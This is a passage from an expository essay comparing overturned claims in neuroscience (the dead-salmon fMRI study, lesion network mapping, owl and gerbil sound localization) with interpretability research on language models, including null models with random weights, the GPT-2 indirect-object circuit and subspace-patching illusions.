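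The team then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the matching neuron. On questions the model could normally answer, the right answer appeared among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for something else. They used whichever activation strength worked best for each name, so the 63.3% is probably too high. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tried. Some neurons also matched more than one name, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

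These results can be reconciled, because a neuron that identifies Obama need not store his birthplace or his wife's name. Yona and colleagues describe their neurons as access points to circuits spread through the model, and later layers could supply the facts once the model has identified the person. Neither study supports the popular view that each fact is stored in one particular layer.

### Why the claims changed

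Much of the error about Broca's area came from coarse tools. Broca could see only the surface of a large injury, and later scanners and electrodes made distinctions he could not. Better resolution would have helped much less with locating facts in language models. Researchers could read and change every weight from the start, and apart from the blurring in causal tracing, the errors were in their inferences.

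The amygdala claim suffered more from a loose definition. "Fear" covered learning about a shock, recognising a frightened face and panicking for lack of air, and a patient could lose some of these and keep others. "Knowledge" was similarly ambiguous in work on language models. Meng and colleagues meant an association that survives rewording, while Niu and colleagues also required it to survive synonyms and reversal, so the two groups could accept the same edits but disagree about whether ROME had changed the model's knowledge. Seeing a face is easier to define, which may be one reason the fusiform claim lasted.

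In language models, the most damaging mistake was to assume that a location stores a fact because changing it affects the output. Neuroscientists risk a similar mistake when they silence a brain region, such as Nif in finches. Joshi and colleagues give the general rule that an effect from intervening at one location doesn't show that only that location could produce it. Researchers can easily check this in a neural network by trying to make an equally good edit somewhere else. Meng and colleagues compared layers only on average, but the fact-by-fact comparison showed that the traces did not reliably predict where an edit would work.

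## Results that also appear when there is nothing to find

Some findings come from the method of analysis and would have appeared whatever the researchers had studied. To check for this, researchers can run the same analysis on a null model, which is a system or dataset that they know lacks the effect. If the analysis gives the same result there, the original result is poor evidence for the claim.

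### A dead salmon and 499 resting people

The simplest null model is pure chance. Suppose an experiment compares task with rest in 150,000 voxels, and nothing in the brain actually changes. If researchers call a voxel active whenever its p-value is below 0.05, they should expect

150,000 × 0.05 = 7,500

active voxels. A threshold of 0.001 still leaves 150. Far fewer tests can cause the same trouble. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent tests at threshold α is

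1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

When there are no real effects and the threshold is 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 independent tests and 99.4% for 100. The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 150,000 voxels, a result then needs a p-value below about 0.0000003, which few real effects would reach in a small study.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Without correction for multiple comparisons, 16 of about 8,000 voxels passed a significance threshold of 0.001, including a cluster in the salmon's brain. Chance alone would produce about 8 on average, and they would tend to clump because neighbouring voxels share noise. After correction, no voxels passed. The study showed that uncorrected thresholds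 are unreliable, but it didn't overturn any particular finding about humans.

As a compromise, many researchers applied a fairly lenient threshold to each voxel, then counted only clusters of neighbouring voxels that seemed too large to be chance. This requires a model of how noise spreads between neighbours. In 2016 Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested the models in three popular software packages. They ran nearly three million group analyses on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, treating the scans as if the people had been doing a task. About 5% of the analyses should have produced a false cluster, but with some settings up to 70% did. Real noise spreads further than it does in the models, so large clusters form by chance more often than expected. False clusters were much more common with a voxel threshold of 0.01 than with 0.001.

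The paper originally warned that its results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. A published correction changed this to "a number of" studies and limited the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the riskiest settings, and that many more had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The number of papers in either group is not the number of overturned claims, because a strong effect would also pass a stricter test.

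### Lesion network mapping

A newer dispute concerns patients who have the same symptom but damage in quite different places. Lesion network mapping looks for a network that the damaged places have in common. It has three steps:

1. Mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain.
2. In scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest, find the regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the site of the lesion.
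3. Average the resulting maps over all the patients, to find regions connected to most of the lesions.

According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Martijn van den Heuvel became suspicious in December 2024, when he noticed how similar the published network for psychosis was to those for addiction and depression. Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, traced the similarity to the arithmetic. Let *C* be a table of the connections between all regions in the healthy brains, with one row per region. The three steps then reduce to

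map = sum, over all patients, of the average row of *C* for the regions in that patient's lesion

The patients determine only which rows are summed, and the rows are the same for every disease. The short version gave nearly the same maps as the standard software (an average correlation of 0.96) in under 10 seconds instead of 10 to 12 hours.

An invented brain with four regions shows the problem. One region is a hub with strong connections to the other three, which have only weak connections to each other:

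| Lesion in | Hub | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| P | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Suppose one disease follows lesions in P and Q, and another follows lesions in Q and R. Averaging the rows gives values for the hub, P, Q and R of 0.6, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 for the first disease, and 0.6, 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55 for the second. The hub scores highest on both maps, although no patient had damage there. With many scattered lesions, the map approaches the sum of all the rows, which depends on how well connected each region is, not on the disease. Van den Heuvel's team found that sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical size for these studies, produced maps whose correlation with this sum exceeded 0.62.

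The team found 201 papers on the method, covering 101 conditions, and reanalysed 102 maps from 72 of them. Of these maps, 78 significantly resembled the sum of the rows. Regions such as the insula and the anterior cingulate appeared in up to 74% of them.

The team also took lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The resulting maps had a median correlation with the original map of 0.75 in one version of this test and 0.84 in another. Scrambling the connections in *C* while keeping each region's number of connections barely changed some maps, and the new maps for autism correlated with the original at about 0.95.

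Every map is a sum of rows of *C*, so general properties of *C* should explain most of any map, including an accurate one. The team found that nine of these properties, such as the main modules of *C*, explained 93% of the variance in the maps it could test. This result is therefore less damaging than it sounds, and two diseases could still differ in how much each property contributes.

### The defenders' reply

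Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method at Harvard, responded within weeks. They said they had long known about the overlap and dealt with it by specificity testing, which compares the map for one symptom with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Their reanalysis of real data supported the method. Van den Heuvel replied that no extra test can fix a method that draws every network from one set of connections.

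That reply seems too strong. In the four-region example, the maps share their highest point but differ at P and R, so comparing them would show the difference. The choice of rows does carry some information about the patients, and the question is whether the test can separate it from everything else.

The usual specificity test doesn't screen out such results very well. Van den Heuvel's team simulated sets of lesions that were unrelated to any disease but overlapped a little more than expected by chance. With modest overlap, 64% of the sets produced a region that passed both of the standard tests, and with more overlap, 97% did. Real lesions can overlap for reasons unrelated to the symptom, as strokes do because they follow the arteries.

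A better null model would keep that overlap. *Null models in network neuroscience*, a 2022 review, describes a range from liberal null models, which keep few properties of the real data, to conservative ones, which keep many. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, built a fairly conservative one. They moved each set of lesions around the brain 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and amount of overlap, and kept only regions where the real map had higher values than the random ones.

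Lesions that impair vision still pointed to the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that feeds it. Lesions that cause amnesia pointed to the hippocampus and the cingulate cortex, and the data on stuttering pointed to the putamen, a deep brain structure that helps control movement. No region passed the test for migraine, for 100 artificial lesions, or for 100 lesions mixed from different conditions. A sound test should find nothing in the last two sets.

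The two teams' results partly agree. In van den Heuvel's analysis, the amnesia map hardly resembled the sum of the rows (a correlation of 0.12), while the migraine map resembled it closely (0.70). His team also compared 78 maps with null models based on random lesions, and about 70 did no better than the null models. The migraine result is weak evidence either way because it is based on only 11 locations where people with migraine have less grey matter.

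The claim that the standard averaging step reveals a disease-specific network has therefore been overturned. Some published networks hold up against a better control, but most still need to be tested this way, and many will probably fail. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, thinks the pattern shared by unrelated conditions may itself be interesting. Van den Heuvel's team attributes the pattern to the mathematics, because a different matrix would impose its own pattern on the maps.

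Fox told The Transmitter that the most important test is whether the method helps patients, and at least seven clinical trials are under way. Even a successful trial wouldn't show that the map was specific to the disease, because stimulating a well-connected hub might help with several conditions. To test that, a trial would need to compare the proposed target with one derived from unrelated lesions.

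Researchers continue to use the method. In *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to 21 lesions that cause persistent bodily complaints. They compared the results with those from 97 other lesions and from random locations of the same size, a check that the averaging step alone does not provide. The network centred on the putamen and the right insula, and the insula is among the regions the method finds most often, whatever the condition. In 399 psychiatric patients, shrinkage within this network had a correlation of 0.18 with the severity of bodily symptoms, which explains about 3% of the variation.

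### Networks with random weights

In interpretability, the natural null model is a network with random weights, and researchers have tried it on several of the field's main methods.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used this control on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. With some methods, including guided backpropagation, the map still clearly outlined a bird in the picture. These methods were acting much like edge detectors, which can outline a bird without any trained network. Their maps therefore can't be used to explain what a classifier has learned. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the check because their maps changed with the weights.

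Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of random transformers. Language models then described each feature and used the description to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions were about as accurate for random transformers as for trained ones, so a high accuracy score can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned. The features of trained models may still be more interesting, because the score doesn't measure how abstract a feature is. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "however" is very easy to describe and predict.

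Circuits have the same problem, at least in toy networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found many incompatible explanations, even in random networks, so a circuit that meets the usual criteria isn't proof that training built a mechanism.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test. A researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for the part of the network that holds each of its variables. She then patches the activations in that part and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy. To run the test, she needs a way to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, she can match any network to any algorithm if the translation can be as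 complicated as she likes.

They also showed this in practice with the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Language models with random weights can't do the task, but a flexible enough translation still gave 100% accuracy. The accuracy came from the translation, much as some probes memorised random labels in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. The result shows that a perfect score is not enough evidence by itself. It casts much less doubt on claims that rest on a simple translation, such as a linear one.

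### What a random network still contains

A network with random weights still carries information from its input. Even in an untrained BERT, every word enters as its own list of numbers. Random layers scramble these lists but rarely erase the differences between them. A probe can therefore learn that reviews containing the scrambled version of "terrible" tend to be negative, even though BERT itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

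*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and apply the whole method to the trained network and to *B* random versions of it. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p just below 0.05 if none match.

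The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. Probes for whether a film review is positive did far better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not reliably beat probes on random BERTs at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on random networks only in the middle layers. These results show that accuracy above guessing is not enough to establish what a network's layers have computed. They do not show that BERT has no information about sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences to learn from and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

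The third task was to read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activity. Earlier work had found that probes could do this, and some people took it as a sign of an internal world model. The paper used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and randomised everything except the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly and by the end clearly beat the random ones.

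Much of the geography was therefore already in the embeddings, before the first layer. This counts against the claim that the later layers compute most of it. But the embeddings are also learned in training, so the model had still learned where places are. A null model that also had random embeddings would test whether the model had learned any geography at all.

### Failures the test can't catch

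*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways an explanation can fail into four types, and comparing a trained network with random ones helps with only some of them:

| Failure | Example | Does the test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A lucky result among many tests, or one that changes with the dataset | Partly |
| Misspecification | Even the best circuit reproduces little of the behaviour | No |
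| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | No |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read a property, and researchers claim the network computes it | Partly |

The salmon result was an estimation error, and researchers can make the same mistake by running this test many times. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers at the 0.05 level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004, but the smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is 0.0099, so researchers would need at least 239. The test also gives little evidence about whether a second trained network would produce the same result.

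A misspecified explanation can pass a significance test because the explanations found in random networks are worse. If a circuit reproduces 20% of a model's behaviour and no circuit in a random network reproduces more than 2%, the p-value will be very small, but the circuit leaves 80% of the behaviour unexplained. Researchers have to report how much is unexplained as well as the p-value.

Comparison with random networks catches only some mismatches. It usually shows when a property came from the input. But if training added the property and the network doesn't use it, the trained network will still score higher than every random one. Detecting that takes an intervention, such as amnesic probing.

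The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. A trained network may contain two separate pathways, each able to produce the behaviour alone. A circuit built on either could beat every random network, and the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

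## Whether a circuit depends on how it was measured

A result can beat every null model and still change when someone else analyses the data. The best evidence of this in neuroscience comes from the project in which 70 teams analysed the same fMRI scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gains and losses. The teams used their usual methods to test the same nine hypotheses, each of which predicted activity in a particular brain region.

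*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) reports that no two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant effect was 84.3% for one hypothesis, 5.7% for three others, and between 21.4% and 37.1% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

The teams agreed much more before they turned their results into a yes or a no. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams produced similar maps of activity across the brain. For two of the hypotheses, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the rest, and four of those teams had failed to separate the response to gains from the response to the task in general. When the organisers pooled everyone's maps, the combined evidence supported four hypotheses. Most teams had reported no effect for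 three of those four, so a majority vote would have been a poor guide. The disagreement stayed about as large when the organisers applied one threshold and one set of region boundaries to all the maps, so it wasn't only about where to set the threshold.

Many groups have re-examined the GPT-2 circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Comparing their results shows which parts of a circuit claim depend on the method, although nobody has given 70 teams the same neural network and asked each to find a circuit.

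### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They generated sentences from 15 templates, always with a subject whose name appears twice (John) and an indirect object whose name appears once (Mary). Their main measure was the logit difference:

logit difference = log(P(Mary) ÷ P(John))

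It averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the one that is left. They assigned the work to 26 heads of seven types:

- Duplicate-token heads notice, at John's second mention, that the name has appeared before. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, detect the same thing by another route.
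- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from John.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Backup name movers do the copying if someone ablates the name movers.
- Negative name movers push against the right answer.

The evidence for each type went beyond ablation. To check that the name movers copy names, for example, the team passed representations of names through the heads' weights. The same name came out among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team also found that the S-inhibition heads mostly send a position ("avoid the first name") and, to a lesser extent, the name itself.

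They then tested the whole circuit in three ways. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit, with every head outside it ablated. Faithfulness requires a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|

which was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference. Faithfulness isn't enough, because if the model has two pathways that do the same job, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that for any set of heads *K* in the circuit, removing *K* from both has much the same effect:

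|F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small

If *K* is the whole of the first pathway, removing it makes the circuit fail while the model still works through the second pathway, so the gap between circuit and model is large. Minimality is the opposite check, which tests whether each head in the circuit affects performance, at least when some others have been removed.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team could only sample them. Random subsets and whole types of head gave small gaps. But when the team searched for the worst subset one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

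Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did worse on the easier completeness tests. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the less complete circuit. They reported all of this themselves, so the finding that their full circuit is incomplete is part of the original claim, not a later correction.

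### A new account of the negative heads

Some heads in the model lower the score of the right answer, which seemed odd. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary web text instead of on sentences about Mary and John.

They found that the head follows a general rule. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that appearance and lowers the word's score. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love", and lowering its score makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the head lowers the score of the right answer.

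To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the team deleted everything it does except copy suppression, then measured how far the model's predictions moved:

share explained = 1 − (shift after keeping only copy suppression ÷ shift after removing the head's output)

The result was 76.9% across the web text. This figure covers the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of what the head does, but it doesn't explain when the head suppresses strongly or weakly. The head's weights are further evidence, since for 84.7% of the words in the model's vocabulary, attending to the word makes it one of the ten words the head suppresses most.

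This reinterprets one type of head. The negative effect that Wang and colleagues measured is still there, and their guess about hedging was close, since copy suppression makes the model less overconfident. But the label "negative name mover" described only what the head does to names in one kind of sentence. Copy suppression also accounts for 39% of the self-repair after researchers ablate the name movers.

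### A patch that makes its own pathway

In the proposed circuit, S-inhibition heads send a position signal to the name movers. One way to look for that signal is to search for the single direction in the model's activity whose patching best switches the model's answer from Mary to John. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this kind of search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

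They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third does any work. Now suppose we patch from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1:

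| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along h₁ and h₂ together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch moves the activity along the diagonal between the first two units until their sum matches the other run's. The sum must rise from 1 to 5, so each unit gains 2. The idle second unit now has a value it never takes in normal operation, and the output changes exactly as it would if the patch had targeted the working unit.

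In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues searched for a position direction in the layer-8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. Patching along the best direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for Mary, but patching the entire MLP slightly increased that preference. When the team dropped the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, patching along what remained removed only 13.5%.

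They got a very different result in the residual stream, the shared channel between layers. The patch removed 140.7% of the preference there, enough to make the model prefer John on average, and it still removed 127.5% after they dropped the disconnected part. So the illusion undermines a claim someone might have made about the MLP, but the same experiments support the position signal Wang and colleagues described.

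Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching along one direction is nearly equivalent to editing a fact with ROME. This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that such edits work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, because an edit, like patching, can activate a dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion". They pointed out that in the tiny network, even the direction of the working unit h₃ has a disconnected part, and removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. Makelov and colleagues' test would therefore classify the correct direction as an illusion.

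However, the 20% depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues used the shortened version in their calculation. If we restore its length to 1, as an ordinary patch requires, the output rises from 1 all the way to 5. The same happens with the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves warned that the distinction is artificial here, because relabeling the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. The tiny network shows how the effect arises, but evidence that it matters has to come from GPT-2.

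Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues got nearly the same numbers from patching the MLP direction but disagreed about what they meant. The patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% or more for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues argue that the search therefore failed to find anything, so there is no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues reply that many parts of a model contribute to the same signal, so a part matters if patching it removes half of the model's preference for an answer, even if patching that part alone seldom changes the answer.

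Wu and colleagues also found that the position signal appeared mainly in the attention output of layer 8, where the two most important heads were the ones Wang and colleagues had named. But neither head could flip the answer alone, and both together did so less than 20% of the time. Good results required nearly all the heads in the layer. This narrows the claim that a few S-inhibition heads carry the signal, although flipping the answer is a demanding standard for a single head.

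### What the 87% measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make when measuring a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it, such as what replaces the missing activity and whether to ablate at every word or only some. The seven well-known papers they compared each used a different combination. When they varied these choices for three published circuits, including this one, the faithfulness scores changed substantially.

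Two experiments can both use mean ablation and still test a circuit on different tasks, depending on which sentences supply the replacement values. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that had three different names, none repeated. If they had averaged over the original sentences, in which a name always repeats, the average would have carried the information that some name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit was supposed to compute.

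Researchers also choose whether to ablate heads or the connections between them. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections, but in their faithfulness test they ablated heads and left every connection among the remaining heads intact. The score would still have been 87% if they had proposed different connections among the same 26 heads. Their evidence for the connections comes from other experiments, in which they patched one connection at a time. They also left all the MLPs running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% measures the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

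The 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit, so comparing it with another paper's 80% or 95% tells us little unless both used the same procedure. None of this shows that a head has the wrong role.

In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned the criteria for a good circuit into formal statistical tests and applied them to six circuits, including this one. The circuits built into a network by hand passed, as they should, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees. Like the earlier search for bad subsets, this result gives reason to doubt that the 26 heads are exactly the right set.

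### Repeated names and sets of keys

If the model follows the proposed algorithm and simply discards every name that appears twice, it should do no better than guess when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this with prompts that put an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, far more often than the usual 0.7% but far less often than the 50% expected from guessing. In a control where the extra sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

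Repetition matters, but the three-step algorithm can't be the whole explanation. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined prompts that mention the indirect object two or three times. The model reused the circuit's main heads in the same roles on these prompts, with some extra input connections. The original circuit behaved unexpectedly, which the paper calls "S2 Hacking" after the subject's second mention. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues had included the duplicate-token heads only at that position. With everything else ablated, the circuit may not detect that Mary is repeated too, and so may output her name for a reason that doesn't hold in the full model.

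This evidence supports the roles Wang and colleagues gave the heads, on a wider range of sentences than they claimed, but it also indicates that their algorithm applies only to the sentences they built it for.

The choice of object also matters. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts covering eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which John gave "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. In repeats with newly generated prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%.

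Their stricter scoring may explain why the circuit seems to fail so seriously. They counted any continuation other than the right name as a failure, while Wang and colleagues only compared the two names. The right name has an average probability of 49%, so the model often gives substantial probability to other words. After "gave the keys to", it may well predict "the", as in "the keys to the house", while still giving Mary a higher probability than John. If so, the result doesn't affect the circuit's account of how the model chooses between names, but that choice only partly determines the next word.

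### Why several circuits can fit

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same test. Suppose ten heads each add the same amount to the right answer, and researchers accept any circuit that is 80% faithful. Any eight of the ten heads meet that threshold, which gives 45 different circuits. Requiring minimality doesn't narrow these down, because every head contributes equally. A threshold of 100% would leave only one circuit in this example, but more than one could still qualify in a model with two pathways that can each do the whole task.

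In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit in toy networks. Besides the problem of choosing the parts, they found that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They later examined an automatic method for finding circuits in language models. The circuits it returned varied considerably when they resampled or reworded the prompts, or changed the method's settings. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, but their choices along the way could have had similar effects.

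An algorithm can also match a network that doesn't use it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a case from Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a 1. To test this, they looked for a carry signal they could patch from one sum into another. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

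They found a pair of directions with which such patches often worked. One direction separated sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other changed the model's answer by ten. But the model didn't seem to connect them. When the team ablated both directions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after ablating random pairs. The search had joined two unrelated directions, much as the patch in the tiny network joined an irrelevant unit to an idle one. The team acknowledges that other parts of the model might have compensated for the ablation.

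In Pythia-1B, another small language model, they also made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. This is hard to explain in any other way, since gender doesn't affect verb number in English. They proved that such a false feature exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output.

This helps with the argument over illusions. Wu and colleagues were right that a direction isn't suspect merely because part of it has no effect later in the model. Sutter and colleagues argue that the problem is combining two things that the model treats independently, and they count Makelov and colleagues' illusions as a special case. Their account is weak because, as they admit, they can define "independently" only informally.

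Sutter and colleagues didn't test the indirect-object circuit. A successful patch is weaker evidence when the search that found it had more freedom. Most of the evidence for this circuit should therefore be less vulnerable, because Wang and colleagues patched whole heads and did not search for a direction that gave the desired result.

Many newer circuits also depend on a stand-in for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which researchers often use because its features are easier to name. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable those features are. In GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym could leave only about 11 of the autoencoder's 20 most active features in the top 20, on average across layers. About five remained after a full paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far the stand-in can differ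 from the model for inputs close to a given sentence, and these limits were much looser in later layers.

Part of this instability comes from the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word swaps. The results mean that researchers who trace a circuit through a stand-in for the model also have to test the stand-in. They don't prove that circuits are unidentifiable, and they don't affect the indirect-object circuit, which consists of the model's own heads.

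### What still stands

The main route of the indirect-object circuit has held up under different methods. In this route, some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on its position, and the name movers copy the other name. Wang and colleagues found the route by patching connections and checked the copying in the weights. Wu and colleagues, using a search fitted only to the model's answers, found the position signal in the same layer and ranked the same two heads first.

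Other parts of the claim have changed. Copy suppression has replaced the original explanation of the negative heads, and work on self-repair has begun to replace that of the backup heads. The position signal is spread over more heads than originally described, and the three-step algorithm describes the template sentences better than it describes the model. Still, no one has overturned a central part of the circuit, and most claims about where models store facts have held up less well.

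The roles of the main heads have been more stable than the score for the whole circuit. This is fairly similar to the result from the 70 teams, whose maps agreed better than their verdicts. The list of 26 heads is the least secure part. Wang and colleagues' own search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, and those sets mixed several types of heads in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

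## Naming the algorithm a system uses

Researchers may find the right parts of a system and still be wrong about the algorithm those parts carry out, as happened with the indirect-object circuit. In a well-studied case from neuroscience, different animals seem to solve the same problem in different ways.

### How owls and gerbils locate a sound

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. If the path to the right ear is 5 cm longer, the sound arrives there about 0.15 milliseconds later, and many animals use this delay to judge direction. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for measuring it. A row of neurons receives signals from both ears along nerve fibres of different lengths, and each neuron fires most when its two signals arrive together. For a sound from the left, that happens when

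head start at the left ear = extra travel time in the fibre from the left ear

Each neuron therefore responds best to one direction, and the most active neuron in the row indicates where the sound came from.

Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found nearly this arrangement in the brainstem of the barn owl. Recordings from cats seemed to fit the model too, and textbooks applied it to mammals. But in 2001 McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer reported that many neurons in guinea pigs responded best to delays longer than the animal's head can produce, so these neurons can't each stand for a direction. Their firing changed steeply across the delays a guinea pig actually hears, and the team proposed that the brain compares the overall activity of two broad groups of neurons, one on each side.

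In 2002 Brand, Grothe and colleagues blocked inhibition in gerbils, and the neurons' preferred delays moved close to zero. This suggested that precisely timed inhibition sets the preferred delays, rather than the length of the fibres. Later recordings cast doubt on that explanation, and researchers still disagree about the mechanism in mammals. Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that the best code depends on the size of the head and the pitch of the sound, so there is no reason to expect owls and gerbils to use the same code. Jeffress's model has been narrowed, since it holds for barn owls but is no longer a safe assumption for mammals.

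### Adding on a circle

Small neural networks should be an easier case, because researchers can read every weight. The most studied example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 4 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a "clock" of 113 numbers, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

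Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to add angles. It places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, where

w = 2πk ÷ P

*P* is the modulus (here 113) and *k*, the frequency, is the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The network stores the sine and cosine of each input's angle, then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

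sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores every candidate answer *c*:

score = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only if *c* is the right answer.

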